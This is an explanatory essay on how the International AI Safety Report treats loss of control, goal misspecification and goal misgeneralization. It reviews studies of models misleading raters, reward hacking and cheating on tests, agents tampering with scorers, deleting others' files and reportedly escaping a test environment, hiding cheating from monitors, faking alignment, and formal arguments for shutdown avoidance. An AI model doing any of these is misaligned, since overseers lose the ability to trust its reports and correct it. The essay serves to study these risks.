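# How the International AI Safety Report presents expert disagreement on goal misgeneralization

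## The report and its account of disagreement about loss of control

The International AI Safety Report reviews the scientific evidence on the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI and on methods for reducing those risks. It defines general-purpose AI as AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, chairs the report. One technical problem it covers is goal misgeneralization, in which an AI system learns a wrong goal that fits its training situations, so the error becomes apparent only in new ones.

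The International AI Safety Report treats goal misgeneralization as one possible step toward people losing control of AI systems. The report's explicit statements of expert disagreement mostly concern how likely that loss of control is, rather than goal misgeneralization itself.

### Who writes the report, and how it records dissent

In November 2023, the countries at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, agreed to support a shared scientific report. The interim version, Bengio's *International scientific report on the safety of advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 and was presented at a second summit in Seoul. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed in January 2025, shortly before a summit in Paris. The second, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out in February 2026, before a summit in India.

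Seventy-five experts contributed to the interim version, 96 to the first full edition and over 100 to the second. A writing group, drawn largely from universities and research organisations, drafts the text. Senior advisers and an Expert Advisory Panel comment on it. The panel's members were at first nominated by 30 countries, the EU and the UN, and the OECD joined for 2025. The British government provides part of the secretariat, but no government controls the content, over which the writers had full discretion in every edition. The 2026 list of contributors describes the panel's role as technical feedback only. The writers do not recommend policies.

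Bengio kept companies out of the interim version to avoid conflicts of interest. For the 2025 edition, reviewers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and other organizations sent comments.

The 2025 International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio, includes a disclaimer that it does not represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or the governments behind it. So when the report says that some experts consider an outcome likely, it is describing opinion in the field without committing any contributor to that view. The contributors write that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", but they do not list who holds which position.

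For the interim report, Bengio and the secretariat sought consensus on the panel, circulated a near-final draft, and let members who still disagreed formally record their views. The notes at the end of the report come from only one person, Ciarán Seoighe of Ireland, who found its general tone excessively negative. He granted that the report acknowledges the future of AI is not predetermined, but said its language could leave the impression that humanity's outlook is bleak whatever anyone does, which might weaken its effect on policymakers. He also asked later editions to assess generative AI's effects on education, democratic processes and the information ecosystem, and called the failure to discuss human rights assessments a significant omission.

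Seoighe objected to the tone of the whole document. He did not single out the passages on loss of control or dispute any estimate in them, so his note is weak evidence of disagreement on that subject. The tables of contents of the two later editions list no section of differing views. Partly contrary to his request on scope, Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. They left broader concerns, including human rights, to other assessments, such as one by a new UN scientific panel.

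### How likely is loss of control?

The 2025 edition of the report defines a loss of control scenario as one in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. It distinguishes between passive and active loss of control. In the passive form, people hand important decisions to AI systems whose workings are too opaque, complex or fast for meaningful oversight, or they trust the systems so much that they stop checking. Competition can lead companies or countries to delegate more if doing so keeps them ahead of their rivals. In the active form, the systems themselves behave in ways that undermine control, for instance by obscuring what they are doing or by making themselves hard to shut down. The report focuses on the active form, which has also received most of researchers' attention.

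All three editions describe expert opinion on the likelihood in a sentence or two, and the wording shifts.

| Edition | Expert opinion on likelihood | Where the writers locate the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | Implausible; likely; or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration for its severity | No agreed method for assessing the likelihood; differing expectations about the pace of AI and society's response |
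| First full edition, January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserves consideration for its severity | Mixed evidence about future capabilities and their use, which is hard to interpret and extrapolate |
| Second edition, February 2026 | Implausible; or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention for its severity | Future capabilities, behavioural propensities and deployment |

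The text gives little support for reading the change from "low" to "modest" as a sign that expert opinion grew more worried within eight months. Neither word comes with a number, and the 2025 section on loss of control does not explain the change. The section does report modest progress in the relevant capabilities since the interim version, citing tests of OpenAI's o1 model, but it does not connect that progress to the new adjective, which may be only the result of redrafting.

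The definition of loss of control, on which experts were said to disagree, also changed between reports. The interim report defined it as society no longer being able to meaningfully constrain some advanced AI agents, even once it was clear that they were causing harm. The 2025 definition requires that there be no clear path to regaining control, and the report's three views concern active loss of control, introduced by a remark about "the next several years". The 2026 definition is stricter again, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. An expert whose opinion never changed could therefore give a different answer under each definition.

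The 2026 wording no longer includes the middle view as a separate position. Someone who thinks loss of control is probable and someone who gives it a few per cent chance but worries about the stakes could both call it sufficiently likely to merit attention. The newer sentence is therefore less informative about how opinion is spread, although it is more specific about why people disagree.

Bengio's interim report gives the most candid explanation of why the disagreement is hard to resolve. It says there is no agreed methodology for assessing how likely loss of control is, or when the relevant capabilities might arrive. It adds that, with so little research available, expert opinion can offer some guidance but cannot replace the research. So the three views were never meant as measurements. The later editions drop the remark about methodology from their summaries of expert opinion, but both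 still call the likelihood of the risk "unusually ambiguous".

Experts disagreed much less about the systems that existed at the time. The interim report found broad agreement that known systems posed no significant risk of loss of control, and the 2025 report found the same for active loss of control. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable loss of control.

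### Who holds which view

The 2025 report cites no sources in the sentence that sets out the three views. The interim report's summary sentence also cites none, but a later passage cites sources on each side.

The interim report cites Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) and Gary Marcus's *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) to support the doubters' claim that there had been little progress towards the kinds of AI that others fear. This claim is about the pace of research and doesn't address whether people could control such systems if they arrived. It has also aged badly. Both papers predate ChatGPT, and Bengio and colleagues report that by 2025 leading systems were reaching gold-medal performance on International Mathematical Olympiad questions.

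On the other side, the interim report cites two papers that lay out broad scenarios, one by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues and one by Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell. It cites a third, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023), to show that some leading researchers emphasise these scenarios. Its authors include Bengio and Sören Mindermann, the report's scientific lead. This is not improper, but readers should know that Bengio, who chairs the review, is also a party to the debate it describes.

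Both early editions also cite a public statement, signed by several hundred researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The interim report notes that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 edition drops that caveat and describes loss of control as one of the concerns that led people to sign. A signature shows that someone takes the risk of extinction seriously, but not how likely they think loss of control is.

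Bengio and colleagues cite two surveys of AI experts as evidence that disagreement exists, but don't give the surveys' figures in that passage. They then cite six works for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible, including a 2024 article in *Science* by Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, and a study from the research organisation RAND. They cite four works for the view that such outcomes are implausible. Doubters argue either that AI systems will never develop the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour and prevent it.

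This is an improvement, but it has two weaknesses. First, judging by their titles, two of the four works cited on the doubting side are studies of sceptical arguments rather than statements of them, and Carina Prunkl, a lead writer of the 2026 edition, co-wrote one of these two. Second, the cited views concern catastrophe, not loss of control as such. The 2025 writers pointed out that loss of control need not be catastrophic, and compared it to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. A person might think extinction far-fetched but some lasting loss of control quite possible. None of the three editions cites a source for the claim that some experts consider loss of control itself likely, and a reader cannot tell from these passages whether that group is a tenth of the field or half.

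### From wrong goals to lost control

Bengio's 2025 edition of the report summarizes expert opinion and also makes an argument about loss of control that includes goal misgeneralization. It says the likelihood of active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems gain capabilities that let them undermine human control, and whether some of them use those capabilities to do so.

For the first condition, the report lists ten candidate capabilities, including deception, persuasion, offensive hacking, the ability to make and maintain copies of oneself, and situational awareness, which is a system's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances. Nobody knows which combination would be enough, and better safeguards raise the level of capability a system would need to get round them. The report describes sufficient capabilities as unlikely to arrive within several years,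 but does not rule it out if progress is extremely rapid.

The case for expecting loss of control requires both that an AI system be capable of undermining oversight and that there be some reason to think it would. A person might instruct it to, for example out of malice or a belief that humanity should cede control to superior machines. Most discussions centre on misalignment, an AI's tendency to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. Milder forms already exist. An early version of one leading chatbot told a philosophy professor that it could blackmail, hack and ruin him, which nobody had intended. The International AI Safety Report leaves open whether such incidents foreshadow anything worse.

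The report treats the two goal problems as causes of misalignment, and so as reasons to think the second condition might hold. In goal misspecification, the objective or feedback that developers give a system does not match what they intended. In goal misgeneralization, the system draws the wrong lesson from its training, even when the feedback was correct.

A wrong goal does not necessarily lead to a loss of control, so the report uses mathematical models to connect the two. The intuition is that most goals are harder to achieve reliably under an overseer who might interfere, so a sufficiently capable system pursuing almost any goal has an incentive to escape oversight. The models suggest that if training instils the wrong goal, that goal will disproportionately favour undermining control.

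The report treats this mathematical work with caution. Some key models assume that every possible way of generalizing from the training data is equally likely, which is false. Many also rely on an AI system's "goal", which researchers cannot yet observe directly in general-purpose models. The interim report raised a similar doubt, noting that much of this mathematics assumes a randomly chosen goal, whereas developers have substantial influence over the goals their systems end up with.

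Bengio and colleagues keep the argument and add a third condition, that the deployment environment gives a system the opportunity to do harm. This depends on how critical the surrounding infrastructure is, what resources the system can reach and what it has permission to do. The idea already appeared in 2025 as a qualification to the first condition, and making it a separate condition makes deployers' share of the responsibility more visible. A short text box on how misalignment can arise now covers both goal problems.

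The 2025 edition describes the evidence as mixed on whether goal misspecification or goal misgeneralization will become easier or harder to address as AI systems grow more capable. It does not divide experts into those who expect improvement and those who expect the reverse, and their positions on this question can't be inferred from the three views on loss of control. A researcher may expect goal misgeneralization to be common and still think loss of control implausible, because she doubts that AI will develop the necessary capabilities or trusts monitoring to catch the failures. Another may think loss of control likely but hardly worry about misgeneralization, because he expects flawed feedback or a malicious person to cause it first.

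## Goal misspecification: when the objective or feedback is wrong

The 2025 International AI Safety Report uses "goal misspecification" to cover flaws in the objective developers set and in the feedback or other inputs they use in training. Both are errors in what people asked for or rewarded, rather than in how the system generalized from it.

The interim version, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), describes the same problem in different terms. In its section on loss of control, it warns that AI systems can "game" their objectives by achieving them in unintended and possibly harmful ways. Its example is sycophancy, in which widely deployed language models shift their stated views towards the user's, whether or not the user is right, and get more positive feedback as a result.

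A later section of the interim report explains that this happens because researchers do not know how to specify human preferences and values in a form that can be used for training, so developers rely on imperfect proxies. For example, they often reward a chatbot for text that human evaluators rate highly, but people may approve of text that does not benefit them. Someone may give a high rating to praise for a bad business plan when criticism would have helped her more.

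The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the language of proxies but adds that the imperfect goal can come from a user as well as a developer. A user can therefore misspecify a goal by giving a trained model a careless instruction. The report also defines reward hacking, in which a model exploits a misspecified objective by finding an unintended shortcut that scores well in training or evaluation without fulfilling the objective's purpose.

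### How training made wrong answers more convincing

The 2025 report's main example of misspecification is an experiment from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. According to the report, when people rated text summaries under time constraints, the summaries became increasingly false but convincing, and often contained fake quotations that raters believed.

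Wen and colleagues actually tested question answering and programming, not summaries. They trained two fairly small language models, one for each task. The first had to choose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and argue for its choice. The second had to write a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test supplied with the problem, 34 on average.

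The researchers tried three training signals. Two were for question answering and came from reward models, which are programs that predict human judgements. One was trained on evaluations that people made without a time limit in an earlier study, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, the language model earned a reward if its code passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests.

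Only the people who judged the results had time limits. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes for each answer, and ten students had ten minutes for each program. They did not know whether an output came from the model before or after this training.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | Share of wrong outputs that raters approved, before and after |
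|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, untimed evaluations | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In all three cases the models' accuracy barely improved. After the model was trained on the untimed evaluations, raters choosing between two answers did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so lack of effort doesn't explain the result.

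A comparison in the paper's appendix is the best evidence that the flawed reward was to blame. When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct, accuracy went up, and the models' remaining errors misled people far less often.

The question-answering model invented evidence both before and after training, but what it invented after training was more persuasive. In one example it made up statistics and presented them as quotations, which may be the source of the 2025 report's "fake quotations". The programming model produced code that was harder to read and that passed the raters' own tests even when it was wrong.

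The 2025 summary gets the task wrong and places the time pressure in the wrong part of the experiment. The second mistake matters more because it suggests that developers could fix the problem by giving raters more time. The models learned to mislead from untimed evaluations and from a widely used source of preferences. The hurried raters' judgments show only how well the trained models misled people, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. The phrase "increasingly false" is also too strong, because the models' accuracy hardly changed.

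The 2026 edition replaces the summaries and fake quotations with an example that fits the paper much better. It describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that they were correct, but did not make them correct more often.

### Does misspecification get worse as AI improves?

The 2025 International AI Safety Report calls the evidence mixed but gives two reasons to expect goal misspecification to cause more problems as AI systems improve. People will probably find it harder to give reliable feedback as AI systems take on more complex tasks, and some evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit errors in the feedback, at least in some contexts.

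In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt provide part of the evidence for exploitation. They built nine flawed rewards across four simulated settings: road traffic, a government's response to COVID-19, insulin treatment for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each flawed reward and scored them on the "true" one. They also varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

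For five of the nine rewards, larger agents did worse on the true objective, and in four of those cases the change was abrupt. In one task, the agents controlled cars joining a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller agents let their cars merge, which slowed the traffic a little. Larger agents stopped their cars on the ramp, so the many cars already on the highway moved faster while the people in the stopped cars remained on the ramp.

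This is good evidence that capability can make a flawed reward more harmful, because Pan and colleagues changed the size of the agent and kept the reward the same. It is weaker evidence of a general trend, because four of the nine rewards did not produce the effect, and in one version of Riverraid larger agents did better on both the flawed reward and the true one. The kind of capability also matters, since with another Riverraid reward, longer training lowered the true score but larger networks did not.

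The results also depend on what the researchers chose as the true objective. In the diabetes simulation, larger agents reduced the patient's medical risk further but used more insulin, which counts as misalignment only because the true objective was to keep costs down for a poorer patient. All of these agents learned by trial and error in simulators, so they were very different from today's language models.

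The 2025 report also cites a 2023 paper by Ethan Perez and colleagues, which does concern language models. Larger models in the study were more likely to repeat back a user's stated opinion. But the tendency was about as strong in models that had not been trained on human feedback, so exploitation of feedback cannot be the whole explanation. Models may also pick up the habit from internet text, where people often talk to others who agree with them.

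The 2025 International AI Safety Report notes that greater use of human feedback has substantially reduced some forms of misalignment, such as offensive outputs. This improvement is real, but offensive outputs are an easy case because a rater can recognise an insult at once. The raters in Wen's study, by contrast, often missed a bug after looking for ten minutes. The improvement also came from using more feedback, so it doesn't show what happens when capability rises and the quality of feedback stays the same.

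The other hopeful argument is that AI can help people give better feedback. In a 2024 study of debate, Akbir Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for opposing answers to a question about a text that the judge could not read. Human judges chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they saw no arguments. Weaker language models acting as judges scored 76% with arguments and 48% without. Making the debaters more persuasive helped judges choose correctly, which suggests that this kind of help could improve as AI does.

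The two results are compatible because Wen's raters had no opponent to point out the flaws in a bad argument. Debate has the advantage that one side always defends the correct answer, but on a hard research question, perhaps neither side would know it. Some of the improvement must also come from giving judges information about a text they could not see.

The three editions put increasing weight on exploitation. The interim report mentions observations that gaming can become more common as capability rises, but sets these against better tools for training and oversight and concludes that the direction is unclear. The 2025 report treats exploitation as one consideration among several.

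The 2026 edition says early evidence suggests that more capable systems are more likely to exploit feedback. It drops the 2025 edition's qualification "at least in some contexts" and no longer mentions the fall in offensive outputs. AI assistance with oversight now appears in a separate list of possible remedies. The 2026 edition still describes it as unclear whether current research will be enough to deal with misalignment, but its passage would leave a reader more worried than the 2025 one.

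### Cheating rates in 2025 and 2026

A 2025 experiment by the research group Palisade supports the newer emphasis. The group told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the game's environment in 88% of runs, while the company's earlier o1-preview attempted to in 36%. The newer model cheated more, but it was also trained differently. And since neither model could beat Stockfish fairly, the experiment reveals little about what they would do on tasks they could complete honestly.

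Later tests show how much cheating depends on the setting. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Michael Kouremetis of the security company Dreadnode tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks. Under ordinary instructions, 37.1% of passes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Explicit rules and a threat of failure cut the models' rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, although four models cheated more.

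Other agents' behaviour also affects how often models cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on six leading models. When agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, and had no record of teammates' work, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of those that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. Different instructions or teammates' behaviour can thus shift the rate by tens of percentage points, even when the models' capability stays the same.

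In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan published a comparison of 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The company ran each model through 25 scenarios, five times each, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Cheating included tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent, asked to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was using. The results below combine Gray Swan's figures with those in a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

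| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

These numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that better models cheat more often. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, argues that the risk scales directly with capability. That could still be true of the damage a single cheat can do. InternetUA reports that in July 2026 a group of OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation. A weak model could not have done this, however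 strongly its training had favoured shortcuts.

But Gray Swan's ranking doesn't show that capability reduces cheating either. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI train their models on different data and with different rewards, and they may put different amounts of effort into discouraging shortcuts. Any of these differences could explain the gaps in the table. Even comparing Google DeepMind's three models doesn't isolate the effect of capability, because they come from two generations and may differ in many other ways.

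Greater capability probably also has opposing effects on cheating. A better model can find more loopholes, but it needs them less often because it can finish more tasks honestly. This might explain why o3 cheated so often in an unwinnable chess game while the newest models rarely cheated on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks, though nobody has tested this explanation across the two experiments. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would have to vary it while holding the training method, rewards and tasks fixed, much as Pan and colleagues did with their small agents.

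Low rates also need some caution. The 2026 edition warns that penalising a model for evading oversight can teach it to produce outputs that the monitor misses. A model might also behave better because it recognises a test. Asking a model whether it cheated is no substitute for checking its work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

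## Goal misgeneralization: when the feedback is right and the lesson is wrong

Better feedback would not rule out goal misgeneralization, because training covers only some of the situations an AI system will meet. The 2025 report describes the problem in two ways. In its list of key definitions, a system pursues its objective properly during training but "applies it in unintended ways" elsewhere. In the main text, the system "draws general but incorrect lessons" from its training inputs. The first wording suggests that the system has the right objective but misapplies it. The second suggests that it never learned the right objective, which is closer to what researchers mean, though this wording could also cover ordinary mistakes.

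Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition. For them, an agent misgeneralizes its goal if it keeps its abilities in a new environment but earns little reward there because it appears to pursue something else. To make this precise, they compare two explanations of the path τ that the agent takes. Either an agent pursuing some reward R produced the path, or a "device" d did, meaning a fixed rule that links observations to actions:

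p_agent(τ) = Σ_R p(τ | R) · η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ_d p(τ | d) · η(d)

η is the weight the researchers give in advance to each possible reward or device. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and p_agent is higher on average than p_device.

The researchers tested this method on a 20-by-20 grid. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent had produced the paths that went straight to the goal's former location, and 0.07 for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route. The calculation soon becomes intractable in larger environments, so the researchers relied instead on a plausible interpretation of their trained agents' behaviour.

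In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extend the idea beyond reinforcement learning and add the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Otherwise, the failure is due to a lack of ability. They do not require the system to represent a goal internally.

### Telling it apart from other failures

One way to distinguish goal misgeneralization from misspecification is to score the bad behaviour with the original reward. As Langosco and colleagues point out, behaviour that nobody wanted scores well under a misspecified reward. The simulated cars that stopped on the highway ramp scored well because average speed rose. An agent that has misgeneralized scores badly even on the reward used to train it.

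Incompetent agents also score poorly, but they usually do less harm. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that earned rewards for visiting coloured spheres in the right order while training alongside a bot that knew the order. When the researchers swapped in a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe its own rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned its view upside down instead, it got stuck. Only the first failure counts as goal misgeneralization, because the agent was still navigating skilfully.

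Goal misgeneralization is harder to distinguish from faulty feedback in language models. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave detailed advice on shoplifting even though its developers had trained it to be helpful, truthful and harmless. Shah and colleagues suggest that its training consisted mostly of innocent questions, for which giving an informative answer worked as well as pursuing the goal its developers wanted. If so, this was goal misgeneralization. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they might have preferred the shoplifting advice, in which case the feedback was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed on such questions. Shah and colleagues leave the case undecided, and an outsider could hardly settle it without the training data.

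Bengio's interim report describes this kind of failure in two main passages, neither of which uses the term "goal misgeneralization". In Section 4.4.1, on technical risk factors, the report warns that a system may generalize badly to new situations even after correct feedback, because its training data may not represent the real world. In Section 5.2.1, it lists the same problem as one of two challenges in aligning general-purpose AI, along with choosing a good objective. Both passages cite Langosco and colleagues. The glossary defines only "misgeneralisation" in general, and its example is a recognition error that involves no goal, in which a system trained mostly on pictures of white cats labels a black cat a dog.

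Both interim passages use a better example, in which chatbots are more likely to comply with harmful requests in languages that were rare in their training data. A chatbot that answers such a request fluently has kept its abilities, but it may have learned to refuse only in familiar languages. That would fit the strict definition if the chatbot was also capable of refusing in the rare language.

### The coin experiment

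The 2025 report's main example comes from Langosco and colleagues, who trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else earns points. In training, the coin always lay at the far right, next to a wall. The agent practised on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps and learned to reach the coin reliably.

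The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level. In training, "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward, so the feedback had favoured neither.

An agent running to the right will hit some coins by accident, so how often the agent failed depends on how one counts. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 new levels. It missed the coin in about 41% of them, and a simple program that chose at random between rightward moves did almost as well.

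| Agent | Test levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random rightward moves | 55.50% |
| Ordinary trained agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, pursuing both candidate goals | 65.42% |
| ACE, after a person chose the goal | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent's lead of 3.63 points could come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava. Similarly, the agent in Shah and colleagues' replication earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible.

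ACE is a proprietary algorithm from Aligned AI, the company behind the *CoinRun* paper. It used unlabelled footage from the new levels to identify two goals that both fit the training rewards, and a person then picked one. Armstrong and colleagues claim "a more than four-fold improvement", but they are comparing margins over the random program. The agent got the coin in about 13 more levels out of every hundred. Even the best version missed it in more than a quarter of levels, so their claim to have solved the challenge is too strong.

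An easier remedy was to vary the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably, and more variation helped further. In Shah and colleagues' replication, varying the coin's position within the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere.

Varying the training environment doesn't always work so easily. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they varied the cheese's position within a region near the corner during training, the agent kept using location as a guide until that region was quite large, even though this no longer worked perfectly. Developers also have to know which feature to vary. That is obvious for a coin in a video game, but much less so for a chatbot that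 millions of people will use.

The 2025 report describes the agent's wrong lesson as "visit this location", which is slightly inaccurate. To find out what the agent had learned, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it got there, so it was following a direction rather than trying to reach that location. Yet the critic, the part of the agent that predicts future reward, gave its highest values to positions just in front of the wall. The two parts had learned different wrong goals, so even for an agent this small, it is hard to say what "the" goal was.

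### How much of it is there in general-purpose AI?

Shah and colleagues give an example in which they prompted Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten worked dialogues about simple sums such as "j + o − 6". In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of exactly two unknown letters and then gave the answer. Gopher did well on new sums with one or three unknowns. When it had to evaluate 6 + 2, which has none, it asked "What's 6?" before giving the correct answer of 8. This behaviour fits a goal of asking at least one question before answering.

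Gopher could clearly do the arithmetic, so the case meets the definition. It is also trivial and arose from ten examples in a prompt, without retraining. Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples provide little evidence of how common the failure is.

Based on roughly this body of research, the 2025 International AI Safety Report found "little evidence" that goal misgeneralization is currently a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI. That was a fair description of the research in January 2025, but it does not show that the problem is rare, because hardly anyone had tried to measure it.

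The same sentence suggests that goal misgeneralization may explain why users can manipulate models into complying with harmful requests, and refers readers to section 3.4.1, which describes several of these "jailbreaks". A user might ask the model to play a character who would give the forbidden answer, show it examples of harmful answers, or write in a language that was scarce in its training data. The model may have learned to refuse only requests that look like the ones it saw in training, when its developers wanted it to refuse harmful requests in general. The difficulty with this explanation, as InstructGPT's shoplifting advice shows, is that raters may have rewarded some harmful answers, in which case the feedback was wrong.

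If the explanation is right, goal misgeneralization is behind one of the most familiar failures of chatbots, and it would be odd to call the evidence for its importance slight. The International AI Safety Report avoids contradicting itself only because it offers the explanation as a possibility. It would be better if it also said what evidence could show whether the explanation is right.

Within weeks, Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) reported new evidence in *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The resulting model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code. On a selected set of questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none. The broad misbehaviour did not appear when the users in the training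 examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a security class.

This fits the 2025 report's looser wording well, since the model drew a general lesson from narrow training. It fits the strict definition less well. The model kept its abilities, and its answers were consistent with a goal of doing harm, but the training examples were themselves bad behaviour. The feedback therefore counts as "correct" only if the intended goal was to write insecure code and otherwise act normally, which no ordinary developer would want.

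A study from Anthropic is closer to normal practice. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in coding environments the company had used for real models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to fake good behaviour and attempt sabotage in other settings. The cheating was misspecification, because the environments rewarded it, but the spread of misbehaviour to other settings looks more like misgeneralization. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable there, it kept cheating, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. The flawed reward was the same in both cases, so it can't fully account for the difference.

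Together these experiments are strong evidence that general-purpose models can draw broad and harmful lessons from narrow training. They are weaker evidence about whether this is a *major* cause of misalignment in the models people use, because in both cases the researchers deliberately gave the model bad examples or information about cheating. Neither is a clean case of a model learning the wrong lesson from entirely correct feedback, as the coin game was.

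### From a wrong goal to avoiding shutdown

A wrong goal matters most if it gives a system reason to resist correction. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) argue that highly capable systems will probably develop broad misaligned goals, and that seeking power would help achieve many of them. They expect such a system to behave well as long as it predicts that supervisors would penalize it for misbehaving.

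The 2025 report cites their paper on both goal problems. Sören Mindermann, one of its three authors, was the scientific lead of the interim report. The research community is also small. Victoria Krakovna, for example, worked on both Shah and colleagues' experiments and the mathematics below. Agreement among these papers is therefore weaker support than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Still, the 2025 report's judgement of "little evidence" is much more cautious than Mindermann's paper.

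*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) gives a mathematical version of the argument. Earlier theorems showed that most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. But training does not pick a goal from all possible rewards, so little about trained agents follows from those theorems. Krakovna and Kramar consider only the "training-compatible goal set", every reward function under which the agent's behaviour in training was the best available. In the coin game, this set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

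The agent then faces a situation it never encountered in training. It can shut down, which leads to a final state it visits once, or do something else. Some of the other states are "recurrent", meaning the agent can return to them repeatedly and collect their reward each time. Let V be the expected number of visits to such a state, with later visits counting for less. If the discount on later visits is small enough, V is greater than 1.

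Suppose that shutting down is the best choice under some goal in the set. It must then be worth at least as much as the repeated visits:

r(shutdown) ≥ V · r(recurrent) > r(recurrent)

Swapping the two rewards gives a new goal that fits the training data just as well as the old one, because the agent never saw either state in training. But the larger reward now belongs to the state that the agent can visit repeatedly, so shutting down is no longer the best choice. For example, if the original rewards were 5 for shutdown and 1 for the recurrent state, and V is 3, then shutting down was worth 5 and the recurrent state was worth 3 in total. After the swap, shutting down is worth 1 and the recurrent state is worth 15.

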